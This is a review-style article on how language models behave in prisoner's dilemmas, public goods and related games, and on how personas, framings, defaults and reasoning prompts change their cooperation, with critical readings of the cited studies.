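# Making Language Models More Cooperative: Prompts, Social Incentives and Fine-Tuning on Non-Zero-Sum Games

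## Social dilemmas and how language models play them without intervention

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a given text. Companies train such models further to answer questions, follow instructions and, increasingly, take actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt what they do next. An agent that buys, books or negotiates for someone will eventually deal with other agents and people, whose interests only partly overlap with its user's. Researchers study these interactions using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

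Researchers have tried to make language models more cooperative in four ways: rewording the prompt, writing incentives such as fines into the scenario, training the model on examples of cooperation, and letting the model play and rewarding it for results that are good for the other players too. To judge any of these methods, we need to know how models behave without intervention, and published results on this vary a good deal.

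### The games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's equal loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they don't. In a non-zero-sum game, the total payoff depends on what the players do, so both can gain or both can lose. A social dilemma is a non-zero-sum game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

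The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version. The players choose at the same time, without talking, either to cooperate (the move that serves both) or to defect (the move that serves oneself at the other's expense). The running example has these payoffs, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

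If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 4. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defection earns one point more either way (game theorists say that it dominates), so a player who cares only about points doesn't have to guess what the other will do. If both players reason this way, they get 1 point each when they could have had 3. The exact numbers don't matter much as long as they keep this order. Many experiments use 5 instead of 4, which makes defection more tempting.

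When a game is repeated, defecting now can reduce what a player earns later. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, and it is the simplest form of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with others as long as they cooperate. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points, while one who always defects earns 13 (4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine).

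An even better plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 31 points, because the partner has no eleventh round in which to retaliate. But if both players expect defection in the tenth round, the ninth becomes the last one that counts, so the same reasoning applies to it, and so on back to the start. By this argument, called backward induction, both players should defect from the first round. The argument requires a last round that both players know. If instead the game continues with probability δ after every round, steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), while steady defection is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation does at least as well when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ is at least 1/3. The threshold is the same against a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating. If defecting against a cooperator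 earns 5 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to 2/3, because alternating then does better than steady defection.

People cooperate more when they play repeatedly with the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) takes its human figures from a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues that used the same payoffs as the table above. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner throughout, but only 28.5% of the time when partners changed from round to round and nobody could reward or punish anyone in particular.

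The public goods game extends the dilemma to many players. Suppose four players have 10 tokens each and may put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally. Each token a player contributes therefore returns only half a token to that player. Each player ends with 20 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the pot doubles from 30 to 60 and each player receives 15, so the non-contributor ends with 25 and the others with 15. In the related shared-resource game, players draw on a common stock, such as a fishery, that collapses if together they take too much.

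### From payoffs to a prompt

To have a language model play a game, the experimenter has to describe the game in text and convert the model's answer into a move. Van Duijn and colleagues call the program that surrounds the model a "harness". It builds the prompt, sends it, and processes the response.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used a three-block prompt that is typical of the field. The first block gives the rules, including the payoffs in words and the number of rounds, the second lists both players' moves in every round so far, and the third asks for a move. The model chooses between neutral letters such as J and F instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". The program draws the letters at random for each game so that a preference for one letter is not mistaken for a preference for cooperation. A parser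 then searches the reply for one of the two letters. Gao and Raffo similarly used colours. Their models had to answer with the single character B for blue (cooperate) or Y for yellow (defect), and the program discarded any other answer and asked again. Since a model's output is partly random, experimenters usually run each game several times.

Small choices in this translation can matter a lot. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 play against an opponent who defected in every round. When the prompt included the whole history, the model began defecting within about ten rounds, but then gradually returned to cooperating and cooperated fully after round 50. When the prompt for the same game included only the ten most recent rounds, the model kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble extracting useful information from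 long prompts. Before trusting the results, they also tested whether their models understood the rules and the score, which not all researchers do.

The other major design choice is the opponent. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), for example, tests each model against four fixed policies (tit-for-tat, random moves, constant cooperation and constant defection) and separately against a second agent with the same configuration. A conditional cooperator will appear very cooperative in some of these pairings and uncooperative in others.

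### Two kinds of further training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next word is. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model imitates example answers chosen by the trainers. For a prompt x and a desired answer y₁, y₂, …, the training algorithm raises the answer's probability word by word by reducing the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all its words. To make a model more cooperative, trainers might show it a few thousand dilemmas, each with a cooperative move and perhaps a reason for it. The model does not play any games during this training, so the payoffs influence it only through the trainers' choice of examples.

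In reinforcement learning, the model plays the game. It makes a move, a program gives the move a numerical score called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that moves with high rewards become more likely. Trainers commonly subtract a penalty when the model drifts far from its original behaviour, so that it keeps writing sensible text. What the model learns depends on the reward and on its opponents. If the reward is the model's own points, defecting against a steady cooperator earns 4 rather than 3, and training will push towards defection unless the opponents retaliate. If the reward is the sum of both players' points, it is 6 when both cooperate, 4 when one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperation then earns the model more whatever the other player does (6 against 4, or 4 against 2), so the model no longer faces a dilemma in training, although the game itself is the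 same. A reward like this, designed to express a norm or the welfare of all players, is called a moral reward.

### Three measures that come apart

A model's rate of cooperation, meaning the share of its moves that are cooperative, is an incomplete summary of its behaviour. Suppose a player faces ten rounds against an opponent who always defects. A player who always cooperates has a rate of 100% but earns nothing, while the opponent earns 40 points. A tit-for-tat player cooperates only once, for a rate of 10%, and loses by 9 points to 13. If each of these players had a tit-for-tat partner instead, both would cooperate in every round and earn 30 points, and an observer could not distinguish their strategies.

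So one also needs the total payoff, for the player and for the pair, and a measure of resistance to exploitation, meaning how little a partner gains by defecting against the player. Over ten rounds, a partner who switches from always cooperating to always defecting goes from 30 points to 40 against a constant cooperator, but from 30 to 13 against tit-for-tat. Experimenters often measure this resistance indirectly, by counting how often a model cooperates right after the other player has defected.

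None of these numbers includes effects on people outside the game. Two firms that agree to keep prices high cooperate fully with each other, but at their customers' expense. Few would call that prosocial, which means raising the welfare of everyone affected.

A high cooperation rate did not always go with a high score in a tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), reported in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They put two copies each of an OpenAI model (GPT-4o mini), a Google model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and ten hand-written strategies into a population of 24, used the payoffs in which defecting against a cooperator earns 5, and let the higher-scoring strategies multiply over five phases. The prompt gave the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance was 10%, the Google model cooperated in 85.2% of its moves and the OpenAI model in 87.6%. When it was 75%,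 the chance of another round, δ, was 1/4, far below the threshold at which cooperation can be worthwhile. The Google model's cooperation rate fell to 2.2%, while the OpenAI model's rose to 95.7% and the model was extinct by the third phase.

Oddly, their average scores per move were almost the same, 2.171 for the OpenAI model and 2.207 for Google's. Payne and Alloui-Cros explain that survival depended on beating the population's average in each phase, which only the Google model did. The two averages may also not be comparable, because the OpenAI model played only in the early phases, when there were still cooperators to meet, while the Google model also played the later phases among defectors, mostly copies of itself. Neither the cooperation rates nor the scores are enough on their own to show what happened.

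Gao and Raffo's small study, the work of two high-school students, shows a gentler case. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, cooperated in all 100 rounds with a fixed partner, and since its partner did so too it collected 300 points, against an average of 212.2 for the human players. Phi-mini, another small model, cooperated 28% of the time and collected 177. Qwen looks like the better player here. But no constant defector took part, and a model that really cooperates whatever happens would have earned exactly zero against one. (The prompt also told the models to act as a human with limited ability to compute strategies, so these are not quite untouched baselines.)

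### What the models do

In an early study, Fontana and colleagues concluded that Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were at least as cooperative as the typical human player. The models played 100-round games, each repeated 100 times, against opponents who cooperated at random with a fixed probability from 0 to 1. Llama 2 hardly cooperated at all with opponents who cooperated less than 40% of the time, but switched quite abruptly to cooperating once the opponent's rate passed 60 or 70%. GPT-3.5 adjusted less to its opponent. It cooperated in 20 to 40% of rounds even with mostly uncooperative opponents, and never quite reached full cooperation with cooperative ones. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30% of rounds against every opponent except the one who always cooperated, with whom it cooperated nearly every time.

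There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison with people. First, the human data came from earlier literature, not from people who played the same games. Second, a random opponent cooperates with the same fixed probability in every round, whatever the model has done. Defecting in all 100 rounds therefore earns the most points, which was the prompt's goal, even against an opponent that always cooperates. Fontana and colleagues describe Llama 3's play as exploitative, and it was, but it also came closest of the three models to following the prompt, although the model could not determine that its opponent was random. These models are now several generations old, and the result is mostly of historical interest.

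Opponents that react are a fairer test. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament against 240 classical strategies, a collection that grew out of Axelrod's original one. They used the usual payoffs, with a maximum of 5, and repeated every pairing 20 times. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew in advance, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that the models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and, like them, started by cooperating, punished defection and were generous. The models generally settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and defected against those that mostly defected.

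This result is encouraging if it holds up, but Singh and colleagues do not name the models, so it is hard to use as a baseline. They also compared how quickly the models and ten human participants adapted when an opponent changed strategy mid-game, and they conclude in different places that the models adapted faster than people and that they adapted more slowly. In their table, the models recover in 3.7 rounds and people in 5.4. The table also lists a payoff of 4.25 for a model that cooperated 81.4% of the time. If that is an average per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points with these payoffs, even if the opponent never defects. The broad finding that language models can play competently against reactive opponents is plausible and fits with Payne and Alloui-Cros's longer games, but the finer comparisons with people are best set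 aside.

With newer models the friendly picture breaks up. Affonso tested 25 of them on ten cooperation games, among them four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a shared-resource game. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For scale, Affonso cites an average of about 37% for people in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. A selection of the models, in per cent:

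| Model | Cooperation overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
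| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The middle columns are more informative than the first. They show that Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat, as do most of the models in the upper half of the table, which differ mainly in how reliably they return cooperation. The models also differ in the last column. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds and in none of the tenth, as the 31-point plan recommends, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in more than half of tenth rounds, when nobody could punish it for defecting. In the studies that Affonso cites, people cooperate in 10 to 20% of last rounds. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a value in itself, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction here.

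Overall cooperation rates need more care than they usually get, because the rate of a model that plays something like tit-for-tat depends on its opponents. Opus 4.6 met opponents who had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds (469 out of 648). For Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model that cooperated 39.8% of the time, the share was about half. Some of that difference comes from the models' own play, since reciprocating opponents answer cooperation with cooperation. But some of it comes from the design, because Haiku also had to play other language models, including GPT-5 Nano, whereas Opus and the other expensive models met only fixed strategies, once per game and opponent. So Haiku and Opus probably differ less in how cooperative they are than their overall rates suggest.

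Affonso also reports that OpenAI's models became less cooperative from one generation to the next and Google's more so, but both trends seem shaky. The OpenAI decline, from 50.3% to 1.5%, runs through the company's small models, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, not far below GPT-4.1. Google's rise reversed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the spread between models is far too wide for differences in opponents to explain. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated even with opponents who had just cooperated. A researcher who wants to show that some prompt or training made a model more cooperative therefore has to compare it with the same model without that change, in the same game and against the same opponents, rather than with an average over language models.

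Cooperation also depends on the type of game and model. Recent models almost always defect in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, but in one set of high-stakes scenarios, models chose the socially beneficial action 62% of the time. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) complicates the view that newer models are simply more selfish. Zúñiga Bolívar had four models write whole strategies for the repeated game rather than choose single moves, 25 each of an aggressive, a cooperative and a neutral kind, and turned them into computer programs. Populations of twelve such players then competed, with better scorers replacing worse ones until only one kind was left. When the kinds started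 in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. The highest share of cooperative wins, 70%, belonged to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini. This doesn't contradict Affonso, since the models wrote aggressive strategies whenever the prompt asked for them. It shows how well a model's cooperative strategies fare against its aggressive ones, which is closer to resistance to exploitation than to a rate of cooperation. The cooperative advantage largely disappeared when eight of the twelve players started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves flipped at random. Aggressive strategies then took over in 52 to 77% of runs, roughly in line with their two-thirds share at the start.

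## Assigned personalities, instructions and story framings

The easiest way to change how a model plays is to change the text around the payoffs. One sentence can cast the model as a selfless philanthropist or a ruthless trader, or describe the other player as a friend. A player who cared only about points would ignore that sentence because the payoffs stay the same, but language models often respond strongly to it. The next prompt can easily undo the change by assigning the opposite role, although some fine-tuned models kept trading even when a prompt cast them as exploiters.

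### Personas

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fifteen opening descriptions, or personas, three for each of five attitudes. They included a selfless philanthropist (altruistic), a diplomatic negotiator (cooperative), a ruthless equities trader (competitive) and a calculating politician (selfish). Of the three neutral prompts, one described a helpful assistant, one described a participant in a psychology experiment, and one was blank. None of the personas mentioned payoffs, so the model had to work out what an altruist, for example, would do in a given game.

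The main game was a six-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between two investment projects. Mutual cooperation paid each player $5 and mutual defection $3, while a lone defector got $7 and the cooperator nothing. The model played with four scripted partners: one who always cooperated, one who always defected, one who played tit-for-tat, and one who played tit-for-tat but opened with a defection. Phelps and Russell also randomly varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun, the names and order of the options, and whether the model had to explain its choices. With three versions of GPT-3.5 and two settings for the randomness of the output, this came to 32,400 games. About a tenth dropped out because the model refused to play or gave no valid answer.

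They also used the dictator game, in which the model receives some money and decides once how much of it to give to a partner who has no say.

| Persona | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperative moves (%) | Dictator game: share given away (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67 | 44 |
| Cooperative | 62 | 38 |
| Neutral | 56 | 18 |
| Selfish | 41 | 5 |
| Competitive | 34 | 3 |

The order is roughly what one would expect in both games. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, the friendly personas added only 6 to 11 percentage points to what the model did anyway, while the unfriendly ones took away 15 to 22. Phelps and Russell suggest that conditional cooperation may be the default of these models, which would leave a cooperative persona little to change. In the dictator game, where the model with a neutral prompt mostly kept everything, the friendly personas more than doubled the average gift. (Phelps and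 Russell also compare the two columns and conclude that the repeated game brings out more cooperation. That comparison is shaky, because a perfectly equal split in the dictator game counts as only 50%.)

The averages combine results from four very different partners. With a cooperative persona, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had about seven times higher odds of cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner than with a constant defector. With a competitive persona, the partner made no clear difference in two of the three versions. The effect of the altruistic persona varied most between versions. The two earlier versions cooperated less when the partner was uncooperative, but the November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. This nearly unconditional cooperation raises the cooperation rate but makes the model easier to exploit.

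The cooperative persona did not quite produce tit-for-tat either. Over six rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates once with a constant defector but three times with a tit-for-tat partner who opens with a defection, because those two players alternate between cooperating and defecting. With this persona, GPT-3.5 cooperated about equally often with both partners. Phelps and Russell interpret this as the model forgiving constant defectors more than they had expected. It could also mean that the model was slow to respond when the tit-for-tat partner returned to cooperating.

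The ranking of the attitudes emerged despite the random changes in wording, but those changes also had a large effect. Among simulated players with the same attitude, a difference of one standard deviation between players corresponded to a factor of about 2.7 in the odds of cooperating. Against an uncooperative partner, replacing a neutral persona with a competitive one changed the odds by a factor of about 2.3. Details like capital letters, option names and the exact persona sentence therefore affected cooperation about as much as the attitude did. A researcher who tests one cooperative prompt against one neutral prompt could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the persona.

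A prompt can also state directly what the player should care about, instead of describing a character. Phelps and Russell describe an earlier experiment by Horton, who told models in a dictator game that they cared only about fairness, only about their own payoff, or only about the total payoff of both players. The newer models in the experiment chose as instructed, but the instructions made no difference to older versions of GPT-3. In a prisoner's dilemma, telling a player to care only about the total payoff would remove the dilemma, just as a reward equal to the sum of both players' points does in training.

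### The same persona at different stakes

With newer models, a persona can have the opposite of its intended effect. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five commercial models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player's prompt said "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" in one of five languages. The researchers also multiplied all the payoffs by one of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. Standard game theory predicts that this won't change behaviour, because it only changes the units of the game. For example, multiplying payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0 by ten gives 30, 10, 40 and 0.

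The table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated as a "cooperative" player than as a "selfish" one, over 10,000 games in total. A negative number means the model cooperated more often as the selfish player.

| Model | Payoffs multiplied by 0.1 or less | Payoffs multiplied by 0.25 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
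| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Only two of the five models clearly followed the persona at ordinary stakes, and none did at the smallest stakes. Han and colleagues say their data don't establish why, but confusion between penalties and gains could explain at least part of the result. Their prompt describes a criminal interrogation and gives the payoffs as penalties: 2 each if both players cooperate, 6 each if both defect, and 0 for a lone defector against 10 for the cooperator. If a model mistook these penalties for gains, the game would still look like a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two moves swapped. Mutual defection would appear to earn 6 each, mutual cooperation only 2 each, and lone cooperation 10. A model that followed its persona under this misreading would appear to do the opposite of what the persona called for.

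The Chinese and Arabic prompts could easily cause this mistake, because they list penalties but then ask the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues checked that their program scored the moves correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood the scoring. But misunderstanding alone doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the numbers were very small.

The size of the payoffs also affected overall cooperation. Averaged over personas and languages, Grok's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91% across the ten scales, and GPT-5.4 Nano's between 44% and 68%. Claude's varied by only 8 points, but its persona effect varied by 43. The models often moved in opposite directions as the payoffs grew, so the average over all five doesn't describe any of them well. Sensitivity to the scale also differed about twofold between languages within each model, but the faulty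 goal sentence in two of the languages makes it hard to say how much of that difference comes from the language itself.

If a persona makes an agent more cooperative in a test at one level of stakes, it may not have the same effect at another. An agent that splits costs in fractions of a cent and one that negotiates in thousands of dollars could respond differently to the same persona prompt, even if their situations are strategically identical.

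### Measured social preferences

An adjective like "cooperative" doesn't specify how much weight the other player's welfare should get. Psychologists measure this weight in people and call it social value orientation. The person makes six choices, each among nine ways of dividing points between themselves and someone else. In one of the six, for example, the options run from 100 points for oneself and 50 for the other person, through 75 each, to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. If s is the average number of points that the person keeps over the six choices, and o is the average that the other person receives, the orientation is the angle

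arctan((o − 50) / (s − 50)).

Someone who always takes as much as possible, but lets the other person have more when this doesn't lower their own score, averages 92.5 points for themselves and 55.8 for the other, an angle of about 8 degrees. Someone who always gives as much as possible averages 70 and 86.7, or about 61 degrees. By convention, people above 57.15 degrees count as altruistic, between 22.45 and 57.15 as cooperative, between −12.04 and 22.45 as individualistic, and below −12.04 as competitive, meaning they give up points to keep the other person behind.

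*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) used 56 sets of such choices from an experiment with people. Each prompt contained one set, the resulting angle and its label, and an instruction to act accordingly. Eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba then played the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75% of a pot and leaving 25% to the other. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. If nobody has taken it after six turns, both players get nothing in one version and half each in the other. Backward induction again recommends ending the game at the first opportunity.

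In results pooled across the models, a higher angle made taking less likely at almost every turn. The exception was the last turn of the version in which passing leaves both players with nothing. There, someone who cares about the other player has even more reason to take. The models therefore did more than follow a rule that kind people pass.

But Saponara and colleagues wanted the models to resemble people, not to cooperate as much as possible. They weighted the 56 profiles by how common they were in the human sample and compared the resulting probabilities of taking with those of the human players. The average gap shrank by 36% in the version with the equal split and by 25% in the version that ends with nothing. The results were mostly similar whether the prompt asked the model to play or to predict what a participant would do. But in that second version, tossing a coin at every turn would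 have matched people better than all but two of the models did. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to the human data in the version with the equal split, but it had failed most of a comprehension test about the game. The prompt also included a label for the type of person, so it's unclear how much the six choices improved on a one-line persona.

Saponara and colleagues also had the models make the six choices themselves, without an assigned profile. The results changed with the order of the options, and GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when it predicted a participant's choices instead of making its own. On average, the measured orientation showed no relation to how the models played the centipede game. It seems these models can act out a preference given in the prompt, but the questionnaire does not reveal a stable preference of their own.

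### Stories about the game

People play the same game differently depending on whether it is presented as a Wall Street venture or a community project. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, tested whether models do too. They wrote five contexts: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, a conference where industry leaders make a joint environmental commitment, a talk between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends trying to reach a compromise.

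GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMa-2 each played four one-shot games in every context, repeating each combination of game and context 300 times. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, and the other three reorder its payoffs. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation gives a player more than defecting against a cooperator, so cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. In snowdrift, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so cooperating with a defector is better than defecting too. The prisoner's delight combines both changes, so cooperating is always best.

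The friendship context had the strongest effect. GPT-4 always cooperated with a friend, whatever the game. In the other contexts, it generally cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games. The friendship context therefore raised its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from almost none to full. LLaMa-2 responded to both the story and the game, but less sharply. GPT-3.5 mostly defected everywhere, even in the prisoner's delight, where defection benefits nobody. The story influenced it more than the payoffs did, but neither explained much of its behaviour.

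When GPT-4 explained its choices among friends, it stressed the long-term relationship, although the description of the game ruled this out. A player who expects a friendship to continue is in effect playing a repeated game, in which cooperation can benefit even someone selfish. So a story may change the model's choices by changing how it interprets the game, without making it give more weight to the other player's points. Lorè and Heydari used only one text per context, and some of the texts also mention a goal. In these texts, the friends want a compromise while the colleagues want the same promotion, so we can't tell whether friendship or the wish to compromise made the difference.

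The scenarios in MoralSim (Backmann et al., 2025) have more moral content. Defecting can mean breaking a contract or violating someone's privacy, but it still earns a higher payoff. The story adds a reason against defecting that isn't in the payoffs, so this is not framing in the strict sense. Even with that reason, none of the models tested acted morally throughout.

### Equivalent wordings and suggested values

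A stricter test changes only the wording and keeps the information the same. Wang and Zhang (2026) ran such a test on 82 models from 11 families in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. In their scenario, everyone in the world has to choose option A or option B. In the first wording, those who choose A will survive, and those who choose B will die if fewer than half of people choose B. In the second, if more than half choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than half choose B, everyone will survive. The consequences are the same except in an exact tie.

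Each model answered each wording 20 times. The share of B responses was 4.3% under the first wording, which emphasises individual survival, and 68.8% under the second, which emphasises collective survival. It rose from 0 to 100% for Mistral's models, from 0 to 85% for Llama, from 0 to 71% for Claude and from 9 to 71% for OpenAI's models. For DeepSeek's models it rose only from 25 to 35%, which could be chance.

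The effect was much smaller with reasoning enabled. The second wording produced B in 25.4% of those responses, compared with 81.1% without reasoning. Wang and Zhang call this comparison exploratory, and the two groups may contain different models. But the difference makes sense, because working through the cases shows that A is always safe.

Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative option, which is questionable. Everyone survives if all choose A, just as they do if all choose B. This isn't a social dilemma, because nobody is worse off when all choose selfishly, and choosing B helps only the others who chose B. The jump from 4% to 69% is good evidence that wording can change a model's choice, but much weaker evidence that it makes models more cooperative. Since there was only one text for each wording, we don't know which words caused the change.

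Real software often frames a decision by filling in a default value. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, added defaults to two four-player games. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. The group does best if everyone takes about 11.5, while purely selfish players would take about 18. In the other, each player contributes up to 30 tokens, and the contributions are lost unless they total at least 60. The seven models made a single decision without reasoning first, and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer.

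On average, a default value made the model more likely to choose exactly that number in both games, but the size of the effect depended on the sentence that introduced it. In the shared-resource game, the probability of choosing the default rose by about 70 percentage points when the prompt described the value as "pre-filled" or suggested by the system, and by about 42 points when it invited the model to "select whatever number you prefer". In the contribution game, the increase ranged from 15 points with that invitation to 43 with the "pre-filled" wording.

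An individual model's choice could change completely with the wording. When the default was 26 tokens, an amount that would help ruin the resource and that had no strategic justification, the small model Qwen3.5 9B chose it with a probability of 90% under two of the wordings, 27% under another and 0% under the permissive one. The permissive wording weakened the effect of cooperative defaults as much as that of harmful ones. Filling in a fair contribution may therefore be an easy way to get more cooperation from some models, but whoever controls the form can just as easily fill in a greedy one.

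Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording matters more than the model. This seems right for the shared-resource game but doubtful for the contribution game. There, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemma 4 barely reacted to the default under any wording, while Llama 3.3 moved almost entirely to the suggested value under the neutral wording whenever it wouldn't have chosen that value anyway. It's unclear how long the effect would last. In an earlier experiment with people, a default changed how much they took at first, but the effect faded over repeated rounds after the researchers removed the default.

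### "Both can gain" and "one must lose"

None of the experiments above tests whether a model cooperates more when the prompt says that both players can gain than when it says that one must lose, with identical payoffs. Wang and Zhang come closest, since they describe the same consequences in individual and in collective terms, but both descriptions are about avoiding death and neither mentions a gain. Lorè and Heydari contrast a compromise with a competition, but they also change the relationship between the players.

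The comparison is hard to set up fairly because only one of the two statements is true in a prisoner's dilemma. Both players can gain by cooperating, and neither has to lose. A model that defects after reading that one side must lose may be acting on a false description of the game. A fairer test would use two true statements, for example that both players can earn 3 points, and that either player can earn 4 while the other gets nothing. It would also need several versions of each statement, because small changes in wording matter, and a check that the model can still report the payoffs correctly.

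## Prompts that change how the model reasons about others

A persona prompt tells a model what kind of player to be. Other prompts change what the model works out before it moves, such as what the other player will probably do or what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Some of these prompts greatly increase cooperation, but asking a model to reason more, without specifying what to reason about, has often reduced cooperation.

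### Predicting the other player's move

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, began with two weaknesses of GPT-4 in ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points and mutual defection 5, while a lone defector got 10 and the cooperator nothing. They paired GPT-4 with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that first defection, and changing the option names, the currency or the cover story made little difference. It also defected in all ten rounds when the prompt revealed the program's whole plan in advance. This was selfish, but it earned 95 points, the most anyone can get from this partner. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the prompt simply mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

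The second game is traditionally called the Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different events, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that alternated between the two events, it chose its own favourite every time. They therefore matched in only half the rounds, and GPT-4 earned 50 points instead of the 85 it would have earned by taking turns.

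GPT-4 was able to recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it was correct from the fifth round on, or from the third if it was only watching the game. But in the normal game it had to answer with a single letter, and its choice did not reflect what it could have predicted. Social chain-of-thought gives the model the rules and the history as before, asks it to predict the other player's move, and then asks for a move that takes the prediction into account. With this change, GPT-4 began taking turns in the fifth round, when its predictions became correct.

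Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game. The participants knew that their opponent might be a person or an artificial agent. The opponent was always GPT-4, using social chain-of-thought with one group and not with the other. In the coordination game, the prompt led to more matches and higher scores for the participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the participants' scores showed no clear change. Participants also mistook the prompted version for a human more often.

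The payoffs explain most of this difference. In the coordination game, a player who expects the other to choose ballet gets 7 points for ballet and nothing for football, so the best move depends on the prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more regardless of the prediction, so predicting cooperation helps only if the model already tends to reciprocate. Social chain-of-thought therefore mainly helps with coordination. It may also help current reasoning models less, because they can make such predictions without being prompted.

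### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Universalisation is the moral test of asking "What if everybody did that?", and psychologists have found that people use it when they judge behaviour in social dilemmas. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried it on language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of the same model play fishermen who share a lake with room for 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch. The program then announces the catches, the fishermen discuss them in a group chat, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts twelve months. In two other versions with the same mathematics, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners share a river that their production pollutes.

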